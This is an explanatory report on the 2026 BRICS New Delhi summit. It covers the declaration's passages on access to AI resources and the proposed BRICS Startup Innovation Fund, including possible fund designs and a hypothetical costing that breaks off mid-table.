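# The BRICS startup fund and innovation agenda of the 2026 New Delhi summit

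## BRICS, its 2026 summit and the force of its declarations

BRICS is a grouping of large emerging economies, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and since enlarged. Its leaders held their eighteenth summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted a joint text of 140 paragraphs, the New Delhi Declaration. In it, they backed wider access to what people need to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They also welcomed a network of incubators, organisations that give young companies space, advice, contacts and sometimes money, and agreed to give "further consideration" to a BRICS Startup Innovation Fund. India was meanwhile promoting its own programmes: public funds for research and startups, subsidised computing for AI developers, and GIFT City, an offshore financial centre in the state of Gujarat. How much the joint measures help a founder depends largely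 on what kind of body BRICS is.

### Members, partners and the chair

The name BRICS began as "BRIC", a label that the investment bank Goldman Sachs used in 2001 for four countries. Its economists expected them to be among the world's largest economies within about fifty years, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (*Brief on BRICS*, 2025). The four governments took up the idea in 2006 and held their first summit in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 2009. South Africa attended from 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined on 1 January 2024, and Indonesia joined a year later.

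That makes ten, yet official lists usually have eleven names. The eleventh is Saudi Arabia, which was invited in 2023 and has never clearly confirmed that it accepted. The South African Presidency counted it as a full member in *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India* (2026). Портякова's summit report for the Russian daily Kommersant, *Моди вивенди* (2026), put the official membership at ten. The Saudi foreign minister took part in New Delhi as an invitee, which fits the lower count better. With Saudi Arabia included, the members have 49.5 per cent of the world's population, 40 per cent of its economic output and 26 per cent of its trade, according to Indian government material repeated in IANS's *India plays key role as BRICS shapes an inclusive global order* (2026).

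BRICS also has ten partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners are generally invited to leaders' and foreign ministers' meetings, and may attend others if the members agree by consensus, according to the exam-coaching site Inclusive IAS.

One member chairs the group for each calendar year, hosts the summit and sets the year's themes. The first five members have hosted all eighteen summits so far, so no country that joined in 2024 or later has yet held the chair. India has chaired four times, in 2012, 2016, 2021 and 2026, as Saha, Sharma and colleagues note in *Cooperation for Resilience and Sustainability*, a paper from an Indian policy institute. Brazil handed the presidency to India in mid-December 2025, in what the Parliament of South Africa's *IR committee chairperson congratulates India 2026 BRICS presidency*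 (2025) calls "a symbolic gesture". India's term began on 1 January 2026.

China takes over the BRICS chair for 2027. BRICS has no charter or standing secretariat, according to Anantam IAS's *BRICS Host Country*, a primer for candidates in India's civil service examination. The officials who push a proposal along are therefore largely those of the country in the chair, and after December 2026 they will be Chinese. India can still press for a startup fund, but only as one member among several.

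### How a summit text comes about

BRICS decides by consensus, so "any single member can block a final joint declaration", as The Hitavada wrote in *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026). The members also set their agenda by consensus, according to the think tank India Foundation. A reluctant government can therefore keep a subject off the agenda, or allow it and then negotiate weaker wording.

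Most of the bargaining happens long before the leaders arrive. Officials from each country meet in working groups on trade, health, science, the environment and other subjects, often by video link. India's Ministry of Environment reported that the members held 21 virtual thematic and negotiation meetings and 10 bilateral consultations on the environment alone before their senior officials gathered in August 2026. Ministers then take up what the officials have agreed and sometimes adopt their own declaration, as the transport ministers did in Nagpur in July with BRICS's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026). They can also send a document to the leaders for endorsement. According to India's Ministry of Commerce, the trade ministers agreed to do this with a Strategy for BRICS Economic Partnership 2030, which covers innovation and the digital economy among many other subjects. The leaders' declaration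 combines the results of this work in one text and adds the passages on war and diplomacy that only heads of government can settle.

Much of every declaration is carried over from earlier ones. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to a "BRICS spirit" of mutual respect, sovereign equality, solidarity and several other virtues. The English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) repeats the sentence, with the same list in the same order. Members can easily accept phrases they all accepted the year before, so new passages, and the verbs used in them, are a better guide to what was decided.

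BRICS members can also fail to agree on a joint declaration, as their foreign ministers did in New Delhi in May 2026. They were divided over the war in the Middle East, on which Iran and the UAE were far apart, and India issued a summary in its own name. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) interprets the missing joint declaration as a sign of that split. The dispute had nothing to do with startups. India's text included a passage urging that BRICS cooperation help startups and smaller firms get better access to finance, markets, technology and skills, as reported in The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. But disagreement over a war can prevent members from jointly endorsing even uncontroversial paragraphs, and it very nearly did so again in September.

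### What the wording commits anyone to

BRICS declarations are not legally binding. The group's decisions have no binding treaty framework, according to *What is BRICS?*, a set of study notes from BharatNotes. A declaration does not create a budget line, and neither a startup founder nor a member state can enforce it in court. When the members want firm obligations, they sign separate agreements, as they did in 2021 for a shared constellation of remote-sensing satellites and earlier for the New Development Bank, the lender that the first five members founded in Shanghai.

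A declaration still has practical uses. Officials can cite it as a reason to hold the next meeting, a ministry can tell its treasury that the leaders have backed a project, and the incoming chair gets a list of unfinished business. How much of this follows depends heavily on the verb used. BRICS has no published scale of verbs, so any ranking is a reading of diplomatic habit, but the differences are fairly plain.

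"Establish" is among the strongest terms in the declarations because it asserts that a body now exists, but the body may not open until years later. In 2018, BRICS leaders listed the establishment of a vaccine research and development centre among that year's achievements. The centre launched in 2022, according to an Indian address to the 2025 summit posted by the Embassy of India, Cairo. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the intervening four years.

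When leaders "endorse" a plan, they give political backing to something others have written, as the trade ministers hoped they would do with the ministers' 2030 strategy. Because the plan already exists, officials can start to carry it out, though they may not have the money to do so.

"Welcome" is weaker and easy to overrate. In the New Delhi Declaration, the leaders welcomed "over four hundred meetings and engagements" held in thirty Indian cities during the year. Those meetings were already over, so welcoming them obliged no one to do anything. When leaders welcome a project that has just begun, they approve of it and leave the work to whoever began it.

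"Encourage" refers to what others may do in the future and leaves the choice to them. For example, the leaders encouraged the partner countries' "increasing participation" in BRICS activities. Partners can decide whether to attend more meetings, and the declaration sets no target for measuring their participation.

The phrase used for the Startup Innovation Fund, "further consideration", is weaker than all of these. It commits the members only to keep discussing a fund that does not yet exist and that they have not agreed to create. It also doesn't show why they went no further. One government may have objected, or several may have liked the idea but nobody had worked out who would pay. Because the members decide by consensus, either situation leads to the same wording.

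### The summit of September 2026

India chose the theme "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", and the four nouns are also its priorities for its year as chair. Innovation is the priority that concerns founders. *India's BRICS Presidency 2026*, from the Indian government's youth platform MY Bharat, explains it as promoting digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), emerging technologies, fintech, AI and knowledge exchange. The year was also the twentieth since BRICS began (MY Bharat, 2026).

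The summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. At a business forum on 11 September, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promoted the incubator network and the startup fund to companies and investors. An exhibition of 37 Indian ventures in advanced technology ran alongside the forum, and the leaders toured it the next day. The members met behind closed doors on 12 September. Partner countries, other guests and international organisations joined them for an open session on 13 September.

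The Pioneer's *World leaders arrive in Delhi for BRICS summit* (2026) records the arrival of Vladimir Putin of Russia, Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt, and the vice presidents of Uganda and Nigeria, two of the partner countries. Xi Jinping made his first visit to India in seven years. The UAE sent the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. The headline of the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Lula's Absence and Xi's Boycott of the Vegetarian Menu* suggests that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, stayed away.

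The leaders adopted the declaration on the first day, according to Xinhua's report in People's Daily Online, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Agreement came late, and negotiators had to work around differences between Iran and the UAE, which Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) names as the main obstacle. The Hitavada credits back-channel talks with the agreement. Press coverage understandably focused on the fact that there was a joint text at all, and a paragraph on startup finance was unlikely to have been a major point of dispute. Modi told the other leaders that it was now their responsibility "to translate these resolutions into tangible results".

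### Two declarations from one city

Seven months earlier, at the same convention centre, a different set of governments had adopted another New Delhi declaration, entirely about AI. It came out of the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. The AI Impact Declaration, as this report calls it, is not a BRICS document. Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, endorsed it, along with the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. Ten of the eleven states on the official BRICS list endorsed it, but South Africa and six of the ten partner countries did not.

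The September BRICS declaration is easy to confuse with the February declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), also made in New Delhi, because their subjects overlap. Under "Democratizing AI Resources", one of the February text's seven headings, the endorsers recognised the importance of making such resources more affordable and accessible to all countries. They also took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which means they acknowledged the charter without quite approving it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) likewise sums up the whole document as a set of voluntary principles. Neither declaration is binding, though the February one has far more signatures and the September one comes from a group that will meet again next year to go over the same list.

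The two are formally linked because the text that India issued after the foreign ministers' meeting in May welcomed the AI Impact Summit (NDTV, 2026). The Tribune's *BRICS adopts Delhi Declaration on cities, backs India-led urban knowledge network* (2026) covers a third document with a similar name, a "Delhi Declaration" on urban development that came out of a BRICS forum on cities in June. Newspapers often shorten the name of the leaders' text to "Delhi Declaration" as well, so the safest way to identify it is by its date, 12 September.

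### What counts as an AI resource

The February text refers to "AI resources" without listing them. Other meetings that year were more specific. *BRICS Science Academies Forge AI Declaration for Global South Cooperation* (2026) reports that the science academies of the BRICS countries discussed shared computing infrastructure, joint data platforms and multilingual AI models. With the skills and finance in India's May text, that makes five resources: compute, models, data, skilled people and money.

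A small company in Addis Ababa that wanted to sell a telephone service answering farmers' questions in Amharic would need compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers often count it in GPU-hours, so eight GPUs running for ten days use 1,920 GPU-hours. The company would pay for compute once to adapt a model to its purpose and again every time a farmer called, so its running costs would grow as more farmers used the service.

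A startup also needs an AI model to adapt, because almost no startup can afford to train a large one from scratch. It can download a model whose files are public and run it on rented computers, or it can pay another firm for each use. The second option is quicker to set up, but the supplier can raise the price or cut off access.

The company also needs recordings and farm records, some for training and some held back for testing, because a general model may handle Amharic speech badly and contain little information about Ethiopian crop diseases. A ministry or university may own the best of this data and may not be willing to sell it. The company needs engineers to adapt the model, and agronomists who can tell when following an answer would ruin a harvest.

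Money differs from the other four resources because it is used to buy them, where they are for sale. A startup needs it early because salaries and GPU bills come due months or years before it has paying customers. A bank loan suits a startup poorly when it has little to pledge as security, so founders tend to look for grants or for investors who will take a share of the business.

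## What the New Delhi Declaration says about access to AI resources

The New Delhi Declaration treats AI mainly as a source of economic growth that developing countries should share in. It is much less specific about how those countries would get the compute, models, data, skilled people and money. The most direct call for wider access to "AI resources" came four months earlier, in the text India issued after the foreign ministers' meeting in May.

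### The AI passage

Xinhua, China's state news agency, issued a Chinese summary of the declaration on the day it was adopted. The summary condenses the AI passage to three sentences, which appear in the chapter on sustainable and inclusive economic growth.

In the first sentence, the leaders recognise that AI offers "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", in the English wording of Xinhua's report on the adoption. This recognition states a shared belief and does not require any government to act.

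In the second sentence, the leaders note that using AI for growth and social welfare is essential to a just, fair, equal and prosperous future for all countries, particularly those of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Because the sentence refers to using AI, a government could fulfill it without helping local founders build AI products. It could, for example, help a health ministry buy a chatbot subscription from a foreign company, for which the ministry needs little more than an internet connection and a budget. A local founder who wants to build the chatbot needs GPUs, a model to adapt and engineers to adapt it.

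Only the third sentence is about an institution. In it, the leaders commend the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the high-level meeting on AI governance held with it, for contributing to international cooperation. The conference already existed, so the praise creates nothing new, but it gives China a BRICS endorsement of its AI forum shortly before China takes over as BRICS chair.

None of the three sentences includes a sum of money, a new body or a deadline. But the summary also leaves out the Startup Innovation Fund and the incubator network, which are both in the declaration, so the lack of a phrase like "AI resources" in the summary is weak evidence that the full 140 paragraphs lack one too. As China's state news agency, Xinhua had an obvious reason to keep the sentence about Shanghai.

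### Cables, research data and skills

Other parts of the declaration are relevant to AI resources, though some don't mention AI. Connectivity matters because a company that rents GPUs in another country has to reach them over a network. According to Xinhua's summary, the leaders recognised undersea cables as an important foundation of international digital connections and supported further dialogue and cooperation on them, on a voluntary basis and according to each country's circumstances and priorities. Any member can therefore stay out, and the summary includes no plan to lay a cable.

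The leaders also encouraged every member to nominate a national branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a research body. They "noted" a Chinese proposal for a BRICS network for cooperation on digital ecosystems, which would include an information portal. Noting a proposal is about the weakest way to acknowledge it. A portal could help a founder find a partner or supplier in another member country, but the founder would still have to pay for compute.

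The most concrete measure on data is a shared digital research repository that the members will set up, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics nations to explore new university ranking system, back start-ups* (2026). Modi had suggested that the group consider a science and research repository for the benefit of the Global South fourteen months before the declaration, at the July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, according to PMO India's *PM participates in the 17th BRICS Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil*. The repository's usefulness to an AI developer will depend on what it contains. Published papers would help a company choose a method, but they could not replace the recordings and crop records that the Amharic farming service would need.

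The declaration discusses skills in connection with industry. The leaders affirmed the efforts of a working group on smart manufacturing and robotics, which cover training skilled people and developing shared technical solutions and standards. They also welcomed the start of operations at a centre for industrial competences, set up with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, which organises exchanges on how AI and other new technologies can support industry. These services suit a factory looking to automate an inspection line better than a two-person software startup, although a startup that sells to factories might find customers through them.

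In paragraph 22 of Xinhua's full Chinese text, the leaders condemn unilateral coercive measures that violate international law, economic sanctions in particular, and call for them to end. They list a deeper digital divide among the harms. The paragraph does not mention chips or AI, but sanctions can limit access to computing power. Russia and Iran are under heavy Western sanctions, and a company there may find that a foreign supplier refuses to sell it GPUs or rent it computing time at any price. The governments that impose these sanctions are not BRICS members, and the declaration gives them no new reason to lift them.

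### From Rio de Janeiro to New Delhi

BRICS leaders adopted their first separate text on AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, in July 2025. It is mainly about who should make the rules. The leaders wanted AI governance to have the United Nations at its core, and warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities between countries. A small foreign ministry cannot send experts to a dozen forums, so it's likely to have less say than larger ones in the rules made there.

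In 2025, the leaders had already presented access as one of the results of good global rules. They wrote that governance should ensure "broad and inclusive international collaboration and access, including capacity building for developing countries" and help close digital and data divides within and between countries. BRICS Brasil, the website of Brazil's presidency, added that both developed and developing countries should contribute knowledge, perspectives and resources.

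BRICS leaders stressed the importance of the AI statement in the Rio de Janeiro Declaration, and their foreign ministers recommitted to implementing it in a joint media statement in September 2025. Modi's emphasis at Rio was slightly different. He asked the group to treat promoting innovation as equal in importance to concerns about governance. The New Delhi wording stresses growth, so it is closer to his request than to the warnings of 2025.

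India had meanwhile prepared the AI Impact Declaration of February 2026. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it as of 21 February, and the official list later grew to 92. A group this broad, which included the United States, was unlikely to adopt BRICS language unchanged. The declaration's passage on AI resources refers to enabling "all countries" to develop, adopt and deploy AI, and the text does not mention the United Nations, developing countries or the Global South. "Develop" goes further than the summarised September wording about using AI, because it covers founders who build AI as well as ministries that use it.

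The February text is also more specific about means. Each of its seven headings comes with at least one initiative or set of guidelines.

| Heading in the AI Impact Declaration | What the endorsers put forward | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | A charter to promote access to foundational AI resources and support locally relevant innovation | Take note |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for repeating successful uses of AI in other regions | Take note |
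| Secure and Trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise |
| Science | A network of research institutions that pool their AI research capabilities | Take note |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices that can be scaled up | Take note |
| Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce | Take note |
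| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI and a playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Recognise; take note |

A small company could plausibly use the Trusted AI Commons directly, since it is meant to be open to everyone. A developer who can adapt a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to a local language saves weeks of work. The science network is for participating institutions, so a startup would probably need a university partner to benefit. The charter comes closest to addressing compute, but the declaration does not define "foundational AI resources" or name anyone who will supply them, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

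BRICS returned to the subject in May. India's text after the foreign ministers' meeting noted the opportunities of AI and called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, The Mainstream reported. According to the same report, the text also called for stronger AI governance, so it covered both rules, the concern at Rio, and resources, the concern in February. But India issued it in its own name, without the formal consent of every member.

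The sentence about AI's opportunities passed almost intact from the May text into the leaders' declaration in September, which all the members did adopt. The praise for Shanghai was added in September, and it shows how a consensus text grows. India had its own AI summit to promote and China had its annual conference, so each could accept a friendly reference to the other's event without giving anything up. A promise to share GPUs would have been harder to agree on, because the members would have had to specify how many, at what price and for whom.

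### China's share and the BRICS average

AI resources are very unevenly spread among the members. China is far ahead of the others in AI investment, computing capacity and the number of leading models. The UAE has built large models and has the money to buy chips, and Russia and India also have their own AI developers. Founders in Ethiopia have much less to draw on.

This makes any average for BRICS misleading. Suppose ten members have 1,000 large AI computers between them, with 900 in one country and the rest divided equally among the other nine. The average is 100 per member, but the other nine have about 11 each. If the leading country then adds 500 more, the average rises to 150, although the other nine have gained nothing. It would be accurate to report that BRICS computing capacity had grown by 50 per cent, but that figure would not show whether access had widened. Any test of the declaration's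 aim therefore needs figures for each country, or at least a total that excludes China.

China's lead affects access to models and compute differently. A model is a set of files, so one company can download it without leaving less for others. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the files of some of their models, so a startup in Cairo or São Paulo can already use them without any BRICS agreement. Compute is harder to share because time on a Shanghai GPU that goes to an Egyptian company is unavailable to a Chinese one, and someone has to pay for the chip and electricity. Wider access to compute requires a supplier to sell it at a price startups can afford or a government to subsidize it, as India does for its own developers.

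If China supplied most of the models and computing time, other members would have better access to AI but would depend on one dominant supplier. Some governments may consider that a fair exchange, but others want capacity under their own control, a point South Africa's president raised at the summit.

### Responses to the AI text

Cyril Ramaphosa's proposals were more demanding than anything in the summarised AI passage. According to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), he proposed that BRICS establish an international mechanism for "the independent scientific evaluation of AI". It would test what AI models can do and how they fail, rather than leaving that judgement to the companies that make them. He also proposed principles for human control, mandatory reports of serious incidents and safeguards that get stronger as models become more capable.

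He also called for "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies, meaning capacity that a country controls itself. The word "simultaneous" matters most for access because, if investment comes years after safeguards, countries without AI industries will have to meet standards written by others while relying on systems they don't own. Evaluation can also help with access, since a ministry without its own laboratory could consult the published results before choosing a model for its clinics or schools.

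The proposal would be difficult to carry out. Evaluators need access to the models, and the owners of the most advanced ones may refuse it. Mandatory reporting would also be a large step for a group whose declarations are not binding, and it would go well beyond the voluntary approach of the AI Impact Declaration, which South Africa did not endorse. Ramaphosa did at least ask for a body and for investment, neither of which appears in the leaders' three summarised sentences on AI.

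Chinese commentators were more satisfied with the direction BRICS had taken. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), published the day after the leaders adopted the declaration, presented closing the development gap and bridging the digital divide as two of the group's main tasks. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its optimism fits the interests of China as the next chair. A Fudan University team had already written a report for the 2026 Shanghai conference. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026) aims to cover both the opportunities and the challenges of such cooperation.

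In other coverage, AI was one of many subjects in a 140-article declaration. The headline of Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026) mentioned Palestine, Cuba and the use of local currencies. Governments disagree publicly about those subjects, so they were bound to attract more attention than a paragraph recognising that AI offers opportunities.

On 27 October, six weeks after the summit, representatives of the BRICS parliaments met and expressed support for equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). They also backed faster work on the United Nations' 2030 development goals and the use of digital technology to address problems in developing countries. Unlike diplomats, members of parliament can generally vote on their countries' budgets, but a joint meeting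 cannot do this for them. Any public money for compute or training would still need a vote in national parliaments.

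## The proposed BRICS Startup Innovation Fund

The BRICS Startup Innovation Fund would jointly finance startups in the member countries. India proposed it while chairing BRICS, and in September 2026 the leaders agreed to keep considering it. They did not decide how large it would be, who would pay into it or who would choose the startups. Founders therefore cannot apply, and there is no date for applications to open.

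### From Jaipur to New Delhi

The text India issued in May called in general terms for better access to finance. It also welcomed the launch of a BRICS Startup Knowledge Hub, The Mainstream reported.

The first reports to name the fund date from early August, when the BRICS industry ministers met in Jaipur, India. Their main official result was a joint declaration, according to SuperKalam (2026), a study site that summarises government press releases for exam candidates. *10th BRICS Industry Ministers’ Meeting under India’s BRICS Chairship 2026*, from another study site, GetMarks, lists a Startup Action Plan among the results and puts the fund and the incubator network in a separate row as India's proposals. Revision notes are weak evidence for the exact status of a diplomatic text, but it is plausible that the ministers had a startup cooperation plan they could all adopt, and that India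 had two further ideas it wanted the leaders to take up.

By September the leaders had welcomed the establishment of the incubator network, but the fund was still under consideration, most likely because of its cost. An incubator can join a network by signing a document and naming a contact person, but a fund needs money from a treasury.

BRICS trade ministers, meeting in Jaipur the same week, were cautious even about a safer kind of finance. They agreed only "to study" a BRICS Invoice Discounting Mechanism, according to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *India successfully concludes the 16th BRICS Trade Ministers' Meeting in Jaipur* (2026). In invoice discounting, an exporter waiting 90 days for payment sells the unpaid bill to a financier for slightly less than its face value and gets the cash at once. The financier's risk is modest because the goods have shipped and a customer owes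 the money. The ministers also adopted principles for judging small exporters by their cash flow instead of their collateral when they seek loans. Neither measure helps a startup that has no customers yet, because it has no invoices to sell and no cash flow to show. The official release does not mention the startup fund.

An agency report of 28 August, News Today's *Startup fund, digital agriculture among key BRICS outcomes* (2026), credited India's chairmanship with 20 major initiatives and listed "a proposed Startup Innovation Fund" among the key outcomes. The fund was still only a proposal, which readers could easily miss because the headline omits the word "proposed".

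Modi returned to the fund on 13 September, at the summit's open session. He said "we" had proposed a special fund for startups and innovation to help bring innovative, scalable solutions into use. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti attributed the proposal to the BRICS countries in its headline, but Modi's "we" could equally have meant India. A joint proposal by all the members would be close to a decision, whereas if India made the proposal, the other members have so far agreed only to keep considering it.

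Other headlines went further than the declaration. Business Standard's *Brics 2026* (2026) ran under a headline saying that the declaration "backs startup fund, incubator network", although the article itself calls the fund proposed. Azevedo's *Fundo do Brics para startups pode abrir nova rota de capital* (2026), in the Brazilian startup magazine Startupi, described an initiative "announced" in New Delhi that promises to finance scalable technologies. *BRICS aposta em rede de incubadoras e discute fundo de apoio*, from the Brazilian regional news site Bahia Notícias, reported more precisely that the leaders had agreed to continue assessing the idea and that nobody had yet set up the fund.

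### The wording, piece by piece

In a single sentence that Business Standard quotes, the leaders welcomed the establishment of the incubator network and "further consideration" of the fund "as a potential mechanism to catalyse startups for innovation-led growth". The sentence does not name a committee to consider the fund or give a date for it to report.

The phrase "potential mechanism" leaves the form of the fund open. It could be a pool of money with a manager who pays it out, or a procedure by which national agencies introduce promising companies to one another's investors, with no common money. A later passage points slightly towards the second. According to Business Standard, the fund would address startups' financing gaps "by encouraging the mobilisation of finance", which a body can do without investing anything itself.

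The declaration places those gaps at different stages of a startup's development, and mentions early-stage and growth-stage companies in particular. For example, the company behind the Amharic advice service for farmers might need $50,000 in its first year to record farmers' questions and adapt a model, before anyone can tell whether the product works. Most professional investors consider that sum too small to be worth their time. Two years later, with 20,000 farmers calling, the company might need $2 million for engineers and GPU bills. Investors could then check whether farmers keep using the service, but few in Addis Ababa invest that much. To expand into Kenya and Tanzania after that, the company might need $20 million, and would probably have to look for it abroad.

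These stages need different kinds of funding. A grant or small investment suits the first stage, because most companies at that point will fail and checking each one thoroughly would cost more than the investment. The last stage needs a large investor that can spend months examining a company's accounts. A fund that tried to cover every stage would need several teams, or several other funds working for it.

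The fund would draw on public and private money. Public money can go where private investors see too much risk or too little profit, but a finance ministry has to explain the losses. Losses are normal in startup investing, where the gains from a few successful companies usually have to cover many failures, but they are harder to defend to a parliament when the failed company was in another country. Private investors can accept failures more easily, but they want a return and will favour countries where they can later sell their shares.

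Contributions would be "on a voluntary basis", which is probably the main reason the passage was acceptable to everyone. A government that dislikes the idea, or has no money for it, can let the others go ahead. But voluntary contributions also make it harder to ensure that the fund reaches the countries with the least capital. If India, the UAE and Brazil put in all the money, for example, each would have good reason to want its own founders to benefit, and Ethiopian founders would have no government among the contributors to argue for them.

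The leaders also said that the planned BRICS Youth Startup Platform, an online meeting place for young founders and scientists, is to be "aligned" with the fund. This could mean that young founders would apply for money through the platform, or only that officials will try to keep the two projects from duplicating each other. Business Standard's account of the declaration does not include a share of the fund for young founders or an age limit.

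### Whether AI is a target

The passages on the fund that Business Standard quotes and summarises do not mention AI or any other technology. They describe the fund's purpose as innovation-led growth, which could cover a language model, a cheaper solar panel or a new way to store grain.

India's presidency gave a narrower list, saying that the fund should stimulate work in AI, digital infrastructure, health, clean energy and solutions to urban and climate problems, according to Azevedo. The list is still broad, but it includes AI, and India's intentions carry some weight because it proposed the fund. They do not bind China, which will run the next round of talks, or whoever eventually writes the rules for choosing companies.

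The fund may end up favouring manufacturing because it came up through the industry ministers. The leaders also agreed, separately from the fund, to foster "startup-led innovation" through industrial parks and other national programmes for industrialisation, and that wording is firmer than any they used for the fund. A startup that inspects welds with cameras and an AI model would fit this agenda well, while one that builds an Amharic speech model might have to explain how its work relates to industry.

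Modi's word "scalable" also poses a difficulty for AI companies. Investors call a business scalable when it can serve many more customers without its costs rising nearly as fast. Ordinary software fits this description because another copy costs almost nothing, but every use of an AI service adds to the company's computing bill. A selection committee that took the word strictly could mark AI companies down unless they had cheap compute from somewhere else.

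### What the members have not decided

The most obvious gap is the fund's size, which determines which startups it could help. Azevedo hopes the fund will ease the shortage of capital for late-stage Brazilian companies, whose founders have to look abroad for money to expand. Funding rounds at that stage can easily reach $40 million. A $100 million fund could pay for two such rounds with little left over, or give 1,000 very young companies $100,000 each, before costs. Financing late-stage companies across ten countries would require billions of dollars.

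The members also have not said who will contribute, and a voluntary fund might start with three members or all ten. The choice of manager matters just as much to a founder, because the manager decides which companies get a meeting. The manager could be a development bank, such as the NDB, or a hired private firm. Officials seconded from the ministries would be cheaper, but they seldom have experience picking startups.

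The fund would also need a legal seat. The seat determines which country's courts hear disputes, how the fund's profits are taxed and how easily it can move money across borders. India would have reason to offer GIFT City, and China could offer Shanghai, where the NDB has its headquarters.

Founders could have to give up much more of their companies if the fund invests in dollars rather than local currencies. Suppose it invests dollars in a company that earns Ethiopian birr, and the birr loses half its value against the dollar over the next eight years. The company has to double its value in birr just to be worth what the investors paid in dollars. Investors who expect this will demand a larger share at the start. If the fund worked in local currencies, the contributing governments would bear that loss, which is one reason they may prefer dollars. However, sanctions complicate dollar payments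 to and from Russia and Iran, both BRICS members.

Eligibility is also unsettled. Azevedo describes the fund as promoting entrepreneurship among the members and their partners, but the wording quoted from the declaration contains no rule on this. Founders in Nigeria or Vietnam, both partner countries, therefore cannot know whether they would qualify. Neither can an Indian founder who has registered her company in Singapore or the US state of Delaware, as many do because foreign investors prefer it. She would be excluded if eligibility depended on where a company is registered, but not if it depended on where its staff work, a test that would also admit a few foreign companies with an office in Bengaluru.

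### Three ways to build it

The simplest design, in theory, is a pooled fund. Governments pay into one account, one manager invests the money directly in startups, and a board of contributors sets the rules. A founder anywhere in BRICS would deal with one office and one set of forms. The contributors could also require a balance between countries, for instance by reserving a minimum share for the poorer members.

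Control of the board would be hard to settle if China supplied half the money. With one vote per member, China would have only a tenth of the votes and might reasonably object. If votes were proportional to contributions, the other members could pass nothing without China, which India would be unlikely to accept. Just before the summit, Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) predicted that relations between the two governments would keep improving, but that they would still disagree over the purpose of BRICS. If the board worked by consensus, as BRICS does, voting shares would not matter, but one government could veto funding for another country's startup.

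A fund of funds keeps governments further from the individual companies. They pay into a central fund, which invests in venture capital funds in the member countries, and the managers of those funds choose the startups. The governments set the conditions, which might require a fund to put a certain share into young companies or to raise several dollars from private investors for every dollar it gets from BRICS. After that they have little say. This protects the fund from ministers who favour a particular company, and leaves the choice to people who know the local market. But a country without a venture fund good enough to pass the central fund's checks would get nothing, even though it probably needs the money most.

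In the third design, each government keeps its money in its own agency instead of a common account, and the agencies agree to invite applications at the same time and under the same rules. If a Brazilian and an Indian startup applied together, Brazil would pay the Brazilian one and India the Indian one. Each government would control its own money, which would make the arrangement easy to accept, and none would have to send money to another. The members have already considered a similar idea. A BRICS paper on innovation cooperation from 2025 to 2030 includes a request for "a specific call for proposals on innovation" to fund joint projects.

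Many of the necessary agencies already exist. In Brazil, for example, the research council CNPq gives grants, the small-business service Sebrae provides training and advice, and the network Anjos do Brasil connects founders with individual investors, according to Startup India, the Indian government's startup programme. The design's weakness is that a joint project needs two approvals. If the Indian agency approves a project and the Brazilian one rejects it, only half the project is funded. And because no money moves between countries, the design doesn't help founders whose own governments have no money to spend.

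The declaration's wording best fits the coordinated design, since it includes the word "voluntary" and requires only that finance be mobilised. A fund of funds among a few willing members would also fit. A pooled fund would contradict the word "voluntary" if national contributions were fixed, but not if they were optional.

### A hypothetical $100 million

The members have not agreed on any figures, so every number in this example is an assumption. The example tracks $100 million from member governments through a twelve-year fund of funds.

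The central fund needs staff, lawyers and auditors. If they cost $500,000 a year, or 0.5 per cent of the $100 million, the total over twelve years is $6 million, which leaves $94 million. The central fund divides that equally among ten venture capital funds, one in each member country. Each venture fund must raise three dollars from other investors for every dollar from BRICS, which adds $282 million and brings the total for the ten funds to $376 million.

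The venture funds have costs too. If each charges its investors 2 per cent of their committed money a year for ten years, the fees will total 20 per cent of commitments, or $75.2 million.

| Stage | BRICS money | Other investors' money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments pay in | $100m | none | $100m |
| After the central fund's costs | $94m | none | $94m |
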